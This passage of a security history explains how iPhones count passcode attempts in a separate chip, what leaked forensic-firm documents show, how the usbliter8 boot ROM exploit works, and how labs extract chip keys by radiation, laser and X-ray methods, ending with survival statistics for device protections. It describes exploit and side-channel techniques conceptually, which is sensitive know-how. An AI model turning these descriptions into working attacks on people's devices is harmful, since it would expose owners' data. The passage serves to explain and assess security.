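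## iPhones since 2020: a separate attempt counter, forensic firms and a second boot ROM flaw

On iPhones released before the iPhone 12, the Secure Enclave itself kept the count of wrong passcodes, so an attacker who took over the Enclave could presumably stop the count. Apple moved the count to a separate chip with the iPhone 12, which went on sale in October 2020. Leaked documents from forensic firms suggest that the iPhone 12 and later models were much harder to open than the iPhone 11. In June 2026 the security company Paradigm Shift published a boot ROM flaw, the first for newer iPhones since checkm8 in 2019. The flaw affects the iPhone 11 but not the iPhone 12.

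### How the second chip counts

The separate chip is the Secure Storage Component. Its first version appeared in the iPhone XS in 2018. It had its own boot ROM, random number generator and secret key, as well as sensors for physical tampering and an encrypted connection to the Enclave. A version released in autumn 2020 added what Apple calls counter lockboxes. Each lockbox contains a random number (the salt), a value for checking the passcode (the verifier), a count of attempts and a limit on that count.

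When the owner chooses a passcode, the Enclave combines it with the UID, the root key fused into the main chip. Call the result p. The Enclave sends p and the limit to the storage chip, which generates a new salt and calculates two values from p, the salt and its own key K:

verifier = F(p, K, salt)

secret = G(p, K, salt)

F and G stand for one-way calculations that Apple does not specify. The storage chip keeps the verifier and returns the secret to the Enclave. The keys to the owner's passcode-protected files depend on this secret, so nobody can decrypt the files without it.

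Each later attempt to unlock the phone with a passcode goes as follows:

1. The Enclave calculates p from the passcode and the UID and sends it to the storage chip.
2. The storage chip adds one to the count.
3. If the count is now over the limit, which is ten on an iPhone, the storage chip erases the lockbox.
4. Otherwise it calculates the verifier again and compares it with the stored one.
5. If they match, it returns the secret to the Enclave and sets the count back to zero. If they differ, the Enclave gets nothing and the count stays where it is.

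The storage chip counts an attempt before checking it, so cutting the power after a wrong guess doesn't undo the count. Restoring an old copy of the phone's flash memory, as Skorobogatov did with the iPhone 5c, doesn't reset it either, because the count is kept in the separate storage chip, which responds only to the Enclave it belongs to. Erasing the lockbox also destroys the salt, so even the correct passcode no longer produces the secret.

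### Why control of the Enclave is no longer enough

An attacker who can run any code on the Enclave could calculate p for all million six-digit passcodes in less than a day, at about 80 milliseconds each. But nothing on the Enclave shows which p is right. The verifier and K are both in the storage chip, and having that chip check a value uses up one of the ten attempts.

Trying to raise the limit instead would not help the attacker much. The Enclave sets the limit only when it creates a lockbox, and a new lockbox gets a new salt, which leads to a different secret that does not open the existing files. The limit is also an 8-bit number, so it cannot exceed 255, and 255 guesses would cover only about 0.03 percent of all six-digit codes.

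Breaking the storage chip alone isn't enough either. An attacker who read out K, the salt and the verifier could check any p, but could not calculate p without the UID in the main chip. Every guess would still have to go through the Enclave, which imposes its own delays. Only an attacker who controlled both chips could make unlimited guesses at full speed, and they would again find a six-digit code in less than a day.

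All of this comes from Apple's description of its own design, which is good evidence of what Apple meant to build but doesn't rule out a mistake in the storage chip. The design also doesn't protect keys that the phone has already unlocked and is keeping in memory.

Devices with the same processor can have different protection. Apple kept using the A12 and A13 after autumn 2020, and devices first released from then on have the new storage chip. The eighth-generation iPad and the iPhone XS both have an A12, for example, but only the iPad has a counter lockbox. Every iPhone with an A12 or A13 came out before the change.

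### What the leaked documents showed

Forensic firms distinguish between phones that have been unlocked since start-up and phones that have not. A phone that has been unlocked still has the keys to most files in memory, while the firms need the passcode for one that has not.

In July 2024 the news site 404 Media published a list showing which locked iPhones Cellebrite could open, which the company had given its customers in April. That November the site published a similar document for GrayKey, a passcode-guessing box then owned by the Canadian company Magnet Forensics.

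| Tool and date | iPhones | System version | What the document listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cellebrite, April 2024 | XR and 11 series | 17.1 to 17.3.1 | Fast passcode guessing |
| Cellebrite, April 2024 | 12 and later | 17.1 to 17.3.1 | "Coming soon" |
| Cellebrite, April 2024 | All that can run it | 17.4 and later | "In research" |
| GrayKey, November 2024 | 11 series | 18.0 and 18.0.1 | Full access |
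| GrayKey, November 2024 | 12 to 16 series | 18.0 and 18.0.1 | Partial access |
| GrayKey, November 2024 | All that can run it | 18.1 test versions | None |

An investigator needs fast passcode guessing for a phone that nobody has unlocked since start-up, and Cellebrite listed it only for models without the counter chip. GrayKey's term "partial" is less precise. In 2018 Forbes described a partial GrayKey extraction as unencrypted files plus some information about the rest, such as file sizes and folder names. If the word still meant that in 2024, GrayKey was getting very little data and no passcodes from any iPhone 12 or later model on these versions.

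The documents were leaked, but the firms wrote them for paying customers, who would soon have noticed a false entry. They are a less reliable guide to later months, because "in research" and "coming soon" describe work in progress, and a firm that found a new flaw the following week would have changed the list.

Apple had meanwhile made it harder to keep an iPhone in the state investigators prefer, with its keys still in memory. Since iOS 18.1, released in October 2024, an iPhone that nobody has unlocked for about three days restarts by itself, which clears those keys. GrayKey reportedly had a way around this restart by 2026. Cellebrite reportedly offers "Advanced Unlocks", but outsiders cannot tell from the name which chips it can defeat.

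In a better-documented case from 2026, the FBI told a court that it had been unable to extract data from a Washington Post reporter's iPhone because the phone was in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people who expect sophisticated attacks. Among other things, the setting makes a locked phone refuse the wired connections to computers and accessories that forensic tools depend on. The FBI had no motive to understate its abilities to the judge, but its statement covers only one phone at one moment. The San Bernardino case showed that an agency can truthfully report failure a few weeks before a supplier delivers a working tool.

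### usbliter8: a flaw in a part that Apple bought in

On 18 June 2026 Paradigm Shift, which develops hacking tools for government customers, published an exploit called usbliter8 for the boot ROM of the A12 and A13. Like checkm8, it starts in the repair mode in which the boot ROM accepts software over USB. But checkm8 attacks Apple's own code, while usbliter8 exploits a flaw in the USB controller, a circuit that Apple licensed from the chip-design company Synopsys (Paradigm Shift, *Introducing usbliter8*, 2026). Other manufacturers use the same controller, so the researchers could learn how it behaves from public drivers. The Switch hackers had similar help from Nvidia's manuals.

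Every request from a computer to a USB device begins with a packet that must contain exactly eight bytes. The phone's USB controller writes these bytes into memory without involving the processor, and stores the address for the next write. If a packet is too short, the controller wrongly moves this address backwards. Suppose the space set aside for packets starts at position 1,000 and the address moves back to 980. The next eight bytes then overwrite positions 980 to 987, which belong to something else. An attacker who can move the address far enough can take control of the boot ROM by overwriting data it relies on.

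The controller's fault is harmless by itself on a chip whose memory protection unit blocks the controller from writing outside the area of memory it is allowed to use. The A12 and A13 have such a unit, but their boot ROM leaves it in bypass while handling USB, so every write gets through. Apple could have prevented the break with a different setting, even without knowing about the fault. It did use a similar unit on the same chips to confine the circuit that processes the owner's face for Face ID.

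9to5Mac's *New unpatchable exploit targets Apple devices with A12 and A13 chips* lists the affected iPhones as the XR, XS and XS Max, the three iPhone 11 models and the second-generation SE. Several iPads, Apple Watches and other Apple products use the same chips or closely related ones. The flaw does not affect the A14 in the iPhone 12, or the A11 and earlier chips, though checkm8 already works on the A5 through the A11.

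The A13 was harder to exploit because its boot ROM uses pointer authentication, the same kind of signature on stored addresses that protects the Switch 2's browser. The researchers got around this without forging a signature. They corrupted several parts of memory in stages until they controlled the routine that handles interrupts from the USB controller, then used it to run their own code. Pointer authentication protects only the addresses that carry a signature, so an attacker who can write elsewhere in memory may find another way.

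Paradigm Shift told Apple about the flaw before publishing it and arranged the publication date with the company's security team. Apple could do nothing for phones already sold, so the researchers advised owners to buy newer hardware.

### Elcomsoft's version, four weeks later

An ordinary computer cannot carry out the attack because its USB hardware cannot send such a badly malformed packet. The attacker needs a small programmable board that produces the electrical signals directly. These boards are cheap, so needing one inconveniences hobbyists but does not stop a police laboratory.

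The published exploit was also awkward to use. It could start an altered program in place of Apple's loader, but not in the format that existing repair and forensic software expects. It could also turn on the chip's debugging interface, though hardly anyone outside Apple has the tools to use it.

On 15 July, less than four weeks after publication, the forensic software company Elcomsoft released a more capable version of the exploit for the A12. It lets the user read and change memory, run parts of the boot ROM at will and switch off the signature check, so that the phone accepts altered software in the normal format. These additions were not yet available for the A13. Elcomsoft wrote in *A12 usbliter8 BootROM sigpatches* (2026) that it published its changes to keep several incompatible versions from spreading, and that it was adding the exploit to its own forensic product.

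The original research took an unusual combination of skills, but another company could adapt the result in weeks and will presumably sell it to customers who can use it without those skills or weeks of work. In that respect usbliter8 is an ordinary class break. But someone still has to hold each phone, connect it to the board and repeat the attack after every restart.

### What the Enclave still protects

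Like checkm8, usbliter8 requires a restart and leaves the Secure Enclave intact, so it does not by itself decrypt the owner's files. Since the A10, Apple has also made some of the Enclave's keys depend on how the phone started. In the repair mode that the exploit uses, the Enclave blocks access to passcode-protected data.

Paradigm Shift nevertheless warned that its exploit "opens up wider attack vectors" against the Enclave. An attacker with usbliter8 controls what the main processor passes to the Enclave at start-up, including the Enclave's operating system. In 2020 attackers used checkm8 in this way to reach the blackbird flaw.

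A similar flaw would be less useful to an attacker on the A13 than on the A12. The A13 has a Boot Monitor, a separate circuit that prevents the Enclave from running new code until the monitor has reset the Enclave's processor and calculated a hash of that code. The monitor sends the final hash to the circuit that creates some of the Enclave's keys. If an attacker has changed the Enclave's software, the different hash produces different keys, which can't decrypt the old data. Apple designed this to work even if the Enclave's boot ROM has a flaw. On the A12, the boot ROM itself supplies the hash, so an attacker who controlled the boot ROM could supply a false one.

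None of the iPhones that usbliter8 affects has a counter lockbox, so a second flaw, in the Enclave, could bring back unlimited passcode guessing on them. Judging by the leaked documents, somebody may already have had such a flaw by 2024. Cellebrite listed passcode guessing for the iPhone XR and 11, and GrayKey listed full access to the iPhone 11. Neither should be possible through the main processor alone unless the phone had been unlocked since start-up or the police knew the passcode. The firms have not explained their methods.

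In both leaked documents, access drops sharply between the iPhone 11 and the iPhone 12, the first iPhone with the counter chip. The iPhone 12 also lacks the boot ROM flaw, so forensic firms may have failed on it because they could not beat the counter, because they could no longer break into the start-up code, or for both reasons. An eighth-generation iPad would be a fairer test of the counter by itself, because it has the counter but still has the flawed boot ROM.

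### A flaw that had customers before it had a name

On 7 July 2026 Magnet sued Paradigm Shift and a former contractor in a federal court in Georgia. According to 9to5Mac's *New lawsuit alleges unpatchable Apple chip exploit was developed using stolen trade* (2026), Magnet alleges that the contractor worked for it from November 2023 to November 2024 on a secret capability essentially the same as usbliter8, and that he took this knowledge to Paradigm Shift. The Star's *iPhone hacking firm sues ex-worker over alleged theft of secrets* (2026) reports that Magnet also told the court it had used the flaw to let its customers into iPhones. The defendants and Apple did not immediately answer requests for comment.

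These are one side's allegations. The claim that Magnet already had the flaw is more believable than the claim of theft, because Magnet would know directly whether it had the flaw but has to infer part of the theft. Two teams can find the same mistake independently, as several did with the Switch. There is still some reason to doubt that Magnet already had the flaw, because it has an interest in making its secret look old and valuable.

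Magnet says publication did damage by alerting Apple to the flaw and giving it a chance to fix it. Apple cannot fix the boot ROM in phones already sold, but publication may still have hurt Magnet considerably, because competitors such as Elcomsoft could now offer the same access and Apple could strengthen the software that runs after the boot ROM.

On 21 July Judge Victoria Calvert ordered the article and code taken offline, but noted that the engineer might have remembered the work rather than copied it (Chawake, 2026, *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline*). By then the exploit had been public for almost five weeks, and Elcomsoft's improved version for six days. Sony's court orders against Hotz had also come only after the PlayStation 3 key was public.

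The case is unusual because this trade normally leaves no public record. Magnet has more than 6,000 customers in 100 countries, and its tools are worth most while nobody else, including Apple, knows how they work. The Star also mentions a former contractor for the arms company L3Harris who was sentenced to more than seven years in prison for stealing hacking tools and selling them to a Russian broker. A hardware maker may therefore hear of no breaks because the people who found them are keeping them secret to sell them.

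### How long the boot ROMs held

Measured from the first iPhone with each chip to the first public boot-level break, the holding times are:

| Chip | First iPhone on sale | First public boot-level break | Holding time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A11 | September 2017 | checkm8, September 2019 | 2 years |
| A12 | September 2018 | usbliter8, June 2026 | 7 years 9 months |
| A13 | September 2019 | usbliter8, June 2026 | 6 years 9 months |
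| A14 | October 2020 | None known by December 2026 | More than 6 years |

If Magnet's allegation is true, the private figures are shorter, because the company would have known of the flaw by November 2024 at the latest. That is about six years and two months after the A12 went on sale and five years and two months after the A13. If the contractor was already working on the flaw when he arrived in November 2023, each figure is a year shorter still.

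Much of the increase from two years for the A11 to almost eight for the A12 is due to timing rather than better design. The mistake behind checkm8 had been in iPhones since 2011 and became public when the A11 was only two years old. Apple had removed it from the A12, and the next flaw took years to appear. One exploit then broke the A12 and A13 on the same day, so the A12 held out longer only because it was older, even though the A13 was better protected.

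The same caution applies to the A14's six years without a public boot-level break. In the autumn of 2024, the A12 was as old as the A14 is now and had no public break either, but one of Magnet's engineers was working on the flaw, by the company's own account.

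## What state laboratories can do to a chip

Most of the people who broke the devices described so far used equipment that a determined hobbyist could buy. Huang's circuit boards for the first Xbox cost about $50 each, Skorobogatov's parts for the iPhone 5c cost less than $100, and Chen's team at Microsoft did not plan for attacks that used a chip manufacturer's equipment. Governments can afford that equipment. They keep most of what they do with it secret, but a few leaked documents show what American researchers were trying to do, and university research shows how much of it was feasible.

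### The A4 documents

In March 2011 researchers from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, gave two talks on Apple's A4, the chip in the iPhone 4 and the first iPad. The first devices with this chip had been on sale for less than a year. The talks were at the Jamboree, a yearly CIA-sponsored conference for people who break the security of commercial electronics. The Intercept (2015) published top-secret documents about it that Edward Snowden had leaked.

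Both talks were about the GID (group ID), a second root key stored in the chip alongside the UID. The UID differs from phone to phone, but all devices with the same type of processor share a GID, which they use to decrypt their start-up code. Anyone who extracted the GID could decrypt that code on an ordinary computer and search it for mistakes. The researchers wanted to do this because American intelligence was "highly dependent on a very small number of security flaws", which Apple eventually fixed. The GID would not have let them sign altered code or read anyone's files, but a flaw they found with its help might have worked on every A4 device.

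One team tried to get the key without damaging the phone. According to its summary, *Differential Power Analysis on the Apple A4 Processor*, it had prepared an iPhone 4 for measurements and studied the radiation from the chip during encryption. The other team wanted to take the chip apart, but first had to find out where the key was, because Apple kept the design secret. It compared the A4 with known products from Samsung, the likely manufacturer, and thought fuses would be an ideal place for the key (*Secure key extraction by physical de-processing of Apple's A4 processor*).

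Both teams promised to describe their progress, but neither claimed success. The 2012 programme included a talk on the next chip, the A5, but gave no summary and listed a CIA official as the contact. That could mean the work had succeeded, or just that the organisers had become more careful.

Researchers at the 2010 conference had been more definite about TPMs, the security chips that store encryption keys in many PCs. They announced results for extracting a key from a TPM's radiation while the chip stayed on its circuit board, and had attacked TPMs from five manufacturers (The Intercept's *TPM Vulnerabilities to Power Analysis and An Exposed Exploit to Bitlocker* (2015)). Schneier (2015), in *Can the NSA Break Microsoft's BitLocker?*, pointed out that such an attack works only while the chip is running and holds the key. He did not conclude that the agencies could open any encrypted hard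 drive.

According to the leaked intelligence budget, one project for defeating commercial security products received $35 million in 2012 and had more than 200 staff. By the end of 2013 it was supposed to have new capabilities against 50 products. If one year's budget had paid for all 50, the average cost would have been $700,000 per product, somewhat less than the FBI later paid for its iPhone 5c exploit.

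### One specialist with acid and a needle

Even then, someone without a government laboratory could take a security chip apart. In February 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky, a former US Army computer-security specialist who ran a small consultancy, showed how he had broken a TPM from Infineon, the largest maker of such chips. As *Security chip that does encryption in PCs hacked* (Robertson, 2010) describes, he dissolved the chip's shell in acid, removed layers of protective mesh with the help of rust remover, and placed a fine needle on the internal wiring. This let him read the chip's instructions, which were unencrypted at that point. He also had to avoid traps in the chip's software.

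The work took six months. Tarnovsky said the technique would work on every Infineon chip with the same design, including one in the Xbox 360. Infineon replied that an attacker was "just attacking one computer". Both can be right, because the method applies to the whole family but an attacker still has to treat each chip with acid. According to a reader commenting on Schneier's post, the Xbox chip took Tarnovsky only six more hours, and his laboratory equipment cost about $200,000. If so, nearly all the time and expense went into the first chip.

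### A key recovered from radiation

About ten years after the A4 chip appeared, a team at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany recovered an iPhone 4's UID and GID by measuring the chip's radiation (Lisovets, Knichel and colleagues, 2021, *Let's Take it Offline*).

The chip uses slightly more energy when more of its stored bits change, so its radiation becomes slightly stronger. At the end of a decryption, the chip replaces one set of stored bytes with the final output. Leaving aside a reshuffling of the bytes, the number of bits that change in one byte is the number of ones in

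S(p ⊕ k) ⊕ p

Here p is the output byte, k is a byte of the key and S is the cipher's public table. The attacker knows p and S but not k. For each of the 256 possible values of k, a computer predicts how many bits changed during each recording and compares the predictions with the measured radiation. The predictions for the correct value fit best. This lets the attacker guess the 32 bytes of the key one at a time, which takes 32 × 256 = 8,192 guesses instead of 2²⁵⁶.

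Apple had stacked the phone's memory on top of the processor, so the probe could not get close, and the correlations were so small that the team's graphs show them in thousandths. In N recordings, chance alone produces correlations of about 1/√N. If the true correlation is 0.0005, a million recordings are too few, because chance correlations are then about 0.001. With 100 million recordings, they fall to about 0.0001, and the correct key byte stands out.

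The team used a probe with a flat head 2 millimetres wide, an amplifier and a fast oscilloscope. It tested 625 positions on the chip to find a good spot, then made 500 million recordings in two weeks. The calculations took another week on a computer with two graphics cards. Recovering each key took at most 300 million recordings. The phone still worked afterwards, and its owner would have seen no obvious sign of the attack, because the only part the team had to remove from the circuit board was a metal cover that clips back on.

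With the UID, the team could guess passcodes on graphics cards instead of on the phone. The longest times for numeric passcodes were:

| Digits | On the phone | One graphics card | Eight graphics cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 22 hours | 3 minutes | 26 seconds |
| 8 | 92 days | 5 hours | 43 minutes |
| 10 | 25 years | 24 days | 3 days |
| 11 | 253 years | 243 days | 30 days |

The extraction itself took three weeks, so it saved time only for passcodes of eight digits or more. The software soon improved, and the iPhone hacker tihmstar (2022) reported a time of 27 minutes for an eight-digit passcode on a single card.

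Lisovets and colleagues think the attack described at the Jamboree was probably very similar to theirs. Their result makes it more believable that Sandia succeeded, but does not prove it. They also relied on a public boot ROM exploit, so their attack needed a software break as well as radiation measurements.

Newer iPhones are harder targets because of the Secure Enclave and, from the A9 onward, its protection against power analysis. The Bochum team made the Enclave in newer phones encrypt chosen data, but had not yet tried to recover a key and would not predict how hard that would be. *Side Channel Attacks on Real-World Devices*, from North Carolina State University, describes another iPhone experiment in which the radiation revealed the encryption circuit's inputs and outputs, but not the key. Researchers have published physical attacks on newer server chips, but no comparable key extraction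 from a recent iPhone is widely known.

### Reading a chip through its back

Wiring covers the front of a chip, but the back is mostly plain silicon, which infrared light can pass through. The light a transistor reflects changes slightly with its voltage, so chip companies use laser microscopes to look for faults in working chips. An attacker can use the same equipment to read data.

In *On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing*, Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues (2017) used the technique on a chip whose circuits the buyer configures by loading an encrypted design file. TU Graz (2021) identifies the chip as a Kintex 7 from Xilinx. The chip decrypts the file internally, and the researchers found where the decrypted data passed through and read it there, so they did not need the key. Finding the right circuits and reading the data took less than ten working days. They did not have to polish or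 otherwise prepare the chip, and it kept working.

The chip had 28-nanometre circuits, like the Xbox One's processor. Microsoft had judged that altering circuits this small would cost an attacker too much, but the researchers only had to observe them. Their microscope could only distinguish details of about 1,000 nanometres or larger, so it could not show single transistors. This was enough because an attacker only has to recognise the wanted signal somewhere in the image.

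Lasers can also expose keys in battery-backed memory, the kind that payment terminals erase when someone opens the case. *Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation* describes an attack that reads this kind of memory in a configurable chip by heating it with a laser. A tamper sensor helps only if it detects the laser or the preparations for using it. The researchers built a prototype of a low-cost protective circuit that works even when the rest of the chip is off.

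### Mapping a chip with X-rays

Electron microscopes can show the smallest parts of a modern chip, but only on the surface, so an analyst has to strip the chip layer by layer, which destroys it. X-rays pass through the layers, and in 2024 researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland and several universities used them to image part of a commercial chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres, a world record, according to EPFL's *X-ray world record*.

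Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) describes how researchers mapped part of a chip using a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays and fills a large building. Collecting the data took 40 hours, which an upgrade of the machine could in theory reduce to one. The imaging does not damage the sample, but the researchers destroyed the chip by cutting out a piece less than 5 micrometres wide.

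A circle of that width covers about 20 square micrometres, so a square centimetre contains about 5 million of them. Imaging them all would take about 23,000 years at 40 hours each, or almost 600 years at one hour each. ISI's *Novel X-Ray Technique Maps Microchip in 3D* describes another American research team that aims to image a whole square centimetre in 25 days at a resolution finer than 10 nanometres, but has not yet done so. An attacker who already knew where to look would need to image only a small part of the chip.

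An X-ray image shows a chip's structure, so it can reveal how a protection circuit works and perhaps which fuses the factory has blown, but not a key stored only as electrical charge. The technique can also help defenders. USC Viterbi School of Engineering's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits with a record 4nm* (2024) presents it as a way to check that the factory built a chip to the design and that nobody has altered it.

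### When destroying the chip does not matter

How much these methods are worth depends mostly on what the designer put in the chip:

| Method | Time | Does the chip survive? | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid and needle, 2010 | Six months for the first chip | It runs, but without its shell | One chip's secrets, and a method for the whole family |
| Radiation, UID, 2021 | Three weeks | Yes | One phone's key |
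| Radiation, GID, 2021 | Much the same | Yes | A key that every A4 device shares |
| Laser from the back, 2017 | Under ten working days | Yes | The decrypted design file |
| X-rays, 2024 | 40 hours for a tiny piece | No | A map of that piece |

The GID gives a class break of secrecy, because finding it once would let a laboratory decrypt the start-up code of millions of devices. That could justify ruining dozens of iPhones in the search. The UID helps only with one phone's data, and the next phone takes more weeks of measurement, though Lisovets and colleagues expected to get faster with practice. The laser attack falls between the two, since an attacker has to read a design file only once if the manufacturer loads the same file into all its products.

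Destroying the chip may not matter to an attacker, even if its key is unique. Someone who has copied a phone's storage and extracted its UID can guess the passcode without the phone. But an attacker who wants to keep using the device, or to hide the attack from its owner, needs a method that leaves it working.

### Coruna and the people who leak

Coruna, a collection of iPhone hacking tools, shows that well-funded attackers can keep working attacks hidden for a long time and then lose control of them. The tools attacked software and did not extract keys from chips. The phone's owner only had to visit a website. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) counts 23 exploits, which the developers combined into five complete attacks on iOS versions released from September 2019 to December 2023. Five of the exploits bypass pointer authentication, in which Apple's newer chips check signatures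 on stored addresses. Eleven of the 23 have no number in the public catalogue of known flaws, though Google's analysis is provisional.

Google first detected parts of the toolkit in February 2025, when a surveillance company's customer was using it against selected targets. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group hid it in Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China were using it on fake financial websites to steal cryptocurrency. One of their sites contained a test version that revealed the developers' names for its parts.

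Kaspersky's *Coruna* shows that one of the toolkit's kernel exploits is an updated version of one from Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign that the Russian security company found on iPhones on its own network and exposed in 2023. The updated code checks for a system version from December 2023, so the developers were probably still working on it around then, 14 months before Google saw the toolkit. Apple fixed some of the flaws they had used after the 2023 exposure, but they kept the framework and added new exploits.

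The developers of Coruna, an iPhone hacking tool, probably worked for the United States, though nobody has proved it. Schneier (2026), in *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, quotes a TechCrunch report in which two former employees of the military contractor L3Harris said that its hacking division, Trenchant, had built at least part of Coruna. A security researcher told WIRED that the tool had cost millions of dollars and resembled others publicly attributed to the US government.

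It is not clear how the Coruna toolkit got out. Google suspects a market in second-hand exploits. An insider leak is also an obvious possibility. Peter Williams, who was jailed for selling L3Harris's hacking tools to a Russian broker, was a manager at Trenchant and stole at least eight exploit components over three years, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager of U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. The components were meant only for the US government and selected allies. But no public evidence shows that he sold Coruna, and Pixel Envy's *L3Harris, a U.S. Military Contractor, Likely Built 'Coruna' iPhone Hacking Toolkit* warns against assuming he did.

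A root key would be even easier to steal than a toolkit. The A4's GID key is a 256-bit number, short enough to write on a slip of paper as 64 letters and digits. Apple could fix the flaws that Coruna used, but no update can change a key in the silicon.

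## The holding times compared

State laboratories don't publish their breaks, so this comparison has to rely on public ones. Each holding time in the table runs from a device's launch to its first public boot-level break, or to the first public loss of a root key or signing key if that came earlier. For iPhones, it runs from the launch of the first model that used the chip. The table covers only the first version of each console.

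| Device | Launch | First break | Holding time | Attacker | Route | Could an update repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | November 2001 | Root key, June 2002 | 6½ months | Graduate student | Exposed wires | No |
| Switch | March 2017 | Boot-level, April 2018 | 14 months | Hobbyist groups | Boot ROM flaw | No |
| iPhone 8 and X (A11) | September 2017 | Boot-level, September 2019 | 2 years | Independent researcher | Boot ROM flaw | No |
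| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | Signing key, December 2010 | 4 years 1 month | Hobbyist group | Software flaw, then a mishandled key | Only in part |
| PlayStation 5 | November 2020 | Root keys, December 2025 | 5 years 1 month | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Xbox 360 | November 2005 | Boot-level, August 2011 | 5 years 9 months | Two hobbyists | Glitch | Only in part |
| iPhone 11 (A13) | September 2019 | Boot-level, June 2026 | 6 years 9 months | Company selling hacking tools | Boot ROM flaw | No |
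| iPhone XS (A12) | September 2018 | Boot-level, June 2026 | 7 years 9 months | The same company | Boot ROM flaw | No |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | Boot-level, March 2026 | 12 years 4 months | Security researcher | Two glitches | No |

The choice of end point matters most for the Xbox 360. Hackers took control of its hypervisor after 13 months, but Microsoft fixed that flaw within days of receiving the details, and the start-up code held for more than four years longer. The end point also explains why the last column has no "yes", since a maker cannot change root keys or start-up code in silicon after sale.

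Four devices have no public break of this kind:

| Device | Launch | Age on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 4 | November 2013 | 13 years |
| iPhone 12 (A14) | October 2020 | 6 years 1 month |
| Xbox Series X and S | November 2020 | 6 years |
| Switch 2 | June 2025 | 18 months |

Payment terminals don't fit in either table. Thieves and researchers mostly got card details and PINs by bypassing the protected part, so a terminal could fail to protect its customers at all while the bank's keys stayed safe. Also, nobody knows when most of those attacks began.

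### Counting the devices that still hold

The nine broken devices lasted about five years on average. As an estimate for all 13 this is too low, because it leaves out the four that still hold, including the one that has held longest. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They use the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which gives the share S(t) that survives at least to time t:

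S(t) = product of (1 − d/n)

The product has one factor for each moment up to t at which a device broke. In each factor, n is the number of devices still at risk just before that moment, and d is the number that broke at that moment. A device that still holds counts in n only up to its present age, which is 18 months for the Switch 2.

| Time since launch | Event | At risk (n) | Factor | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
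| 6½ months | Xbox breaks | 13 | 12/13 | 92% |
| 14 months | Switch breaks | 12 | 11/12 | 85% |
| 18 months | Switch 2 drops out | | | 85% |
| 2 years | A11 breaks | 10 | 9/10 | 76% |
| 4 years 1 month | PlayStation 3 breaks | 9 | 8/9 | 68% |
| 5 years 1 month | PlayStation 5 breaks | 8 | 7/8 | 59% |
| 5 years 9 months | Xbox 360 breaks | 7 | 6/7 | 51% |
| About 6 years | Xbox Series and A14 drop out | | | 51% |
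| 6 years 9 months | A13 breaks | 4 | 3/4 | 38% |
| 7 years 9 months | A12 breaks | 3 | 2/3 | 25% |
| 12 years 4 months | Xbox One breaks | 2 | 1/2 | 13% |

By this estimate, half the devices break within 6 years 9 months, and a quarter last ten years. A cruder check puts the ten-year share higher, at 40%, since only five of the 13 went on sale more than ten years ago and two of those, the Xbox One and the PlayStation 4, held for ten years.

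### Why the estimate is fragile

Thirteen devices is a very small sample, and the later steps of the estimate depend on even fewer. Only three were left when the A12 broke, so that break lowered the estimate by 13 percentage points. Greenwood's formula, the usual way to calculate the uncertainty, gives a 95 percent range of roughly 4 to 55 percent for survival to ten years. Even that range is too narrow, because it assumes that the devices break independently and are a fair sample.

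Other reasonable ways of counting give different answers:

| Change to the count | Survive five years | Survive ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68% | 25% |
| Control of the hypervisor counts as a break | 51% | 26% |
| The PlayStation 5's leaked keys don't count | 68% | 30% |
| The A12 and A13 count as one device | 65% | 31% |
| The revised Switch and the Xbox One S count too | 65% | 31% |
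| Only consoles count | 65% | 39% |
| Somebody secretly broke the PlayStation 4 in its ninth year | 68% | 13% |

Counting hypervisor breaks lowers the five-year figure a lot but barely changes the ten-year one, because the same devices fail before ten years either way. A looser end point, such as control of the operating system's kernel, would change both figures. The PlayStation 4 would go from 13 years unbroken to about two, and the Xbox One would be the only console to have reached ten.

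Shared designs are a problem because one flaw can end several holding times on the same day, as it did for the A12 and A13. Checkm8 broke every iPhone chip from the A5 to the A11 at once, but the table includes only the A11, which had lasted two years. Replacing it with the A5, which had lasted almost eight, would raise the five-year figure to 76 percent without any change in the quality of Apple's work.

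Revised models vary widely in how long they hold out. Team Xecuter's modchips beat the revised Switch of 2019 after about a year, while the Xbox One S has still not been broken after ten years.

A secret break affects the ten-year figure much more if the device seems to hold than if it is already in the first table, since most devices in that table failed before ten years. The PlayStation 4 is one of only two devices left at ten years, so a secret break of it would halve the estimate.

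### Earlier tallies

Steil's 2010 list in *Playstation 3 Hacking* gives much shorter times, with a median of about three months for the 12 devices that have a usable figure. Nintendo's handheld DS lasted six months, Sony's PSP two months, the Apple TV two weeks and the first iPad one day. But Steil mostly measured the time to the first unauthorised program, which is an easier target than the start-up code. By his count the Xbox 360 lasted 12 months, not five years and nine months. Comparing his table with a newer one would therefore show an enormous improvement, but a good part of it would come from the change of end point.

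Bushing and colleagues showed nearly the same list at their talk in December 2010. It gives the Wii one month, which conflicts with their own account. According to DLA Piper's *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail*, a transcript prepared for a lawsuit, Bushing first demonstrated unsigned code on the Wii at the 2007 conference, a year after the console's release. A chip that let the disc drive accept copied games had appeared almost immediately after the release. Steil's one month probably refers to that chip, although he left the equivalent attack on the Xbox 360 out of his count.

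Steil also saw the opposite trend. He wrote that hackers had recently been breaking into devices faster, probably because more people had become interested in hacking them.

### How the attackers got in

The wider record, including payment terminals and breaks that an update could repair, has six main routes:

| Route | Cases | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed wires | First Xbox, card readers in payment terminals, iPhone 5c memory | Encrypting or authenticating what leaves the chip |
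| Software flaws | Xbox 360 hypervisor, PlayStation 3 dongle, PlayStation 4 and 5 kernels, Switch 2 | Better code, or a prompt update |
| Boot ROM flaws | Switch, iPhone chips from A5 to A13 | Finding the flaw before manufacture |
| Glitches | Xbox 360, revised Switch, Xbox One | Working voltage and clock monitors, and code that tolerates a skipped instruction |
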